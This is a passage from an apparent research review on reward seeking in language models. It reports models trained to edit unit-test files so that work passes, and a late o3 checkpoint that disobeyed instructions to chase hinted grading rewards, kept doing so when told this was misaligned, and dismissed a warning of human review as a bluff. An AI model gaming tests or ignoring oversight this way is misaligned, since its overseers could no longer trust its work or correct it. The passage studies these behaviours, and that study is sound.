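This is good evidence for one version of the motive claim, since the late checkpoint's choice depended on what it believed the grader would reward. It does not refute Turner's predictions, because the model completed a task without altering the reward signal. The evidence that the dependence grows comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might recognise the implanted beliefs.

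They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to edit unit-test files. For one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than editing them.

Evidence from model internals is more modest. In the forum discussion *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the effects of suppressing internal representations of being graded. This reduced some rewarded behaviours and lowered the reward, but mostly affected style and presentation.

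None of these experiments varies how often a model already reasons about reward when training starts, although Turner's concession makes that important. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method, which is to fine-tune base models so that they start with different probabilities of producing a target sentence, then apply reinforcement learning. Doing the same with reasoning about graders would test whether training amplifies a motive that pretraining supplied.

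*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to the choice that Turner specifies. The prompt gives an instruction, such as to output an odd or even number, while a stray block of grading information hints that disobeying the instruction earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. The late checkpoint followed the hint when the grading information used labels such as "score" and "grade", but not "cost" or "loss", and it sometimes persisted even when the prompt called this misaligned. When told that a human would review its reasoning, it sometimes reasoned that this was a bluff.

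Discussing that experiment, one of the experimenters recalled that many people had taken the checkpoint for a mere reward-on-the-episode seeker, but thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". A commenter disagreed, arguing that only a model close to that type would reveal itself so readily. The experimenter replied that training had not yet put significant pressure on the model to appear aligned, so a model with long-term goals might also have had no reason to avoid taking the reward. Honest tests should distinguish these two types of model, but this checkpoint responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about what its testers wanted it to think, which would make its choice in such a test hard to interpret.
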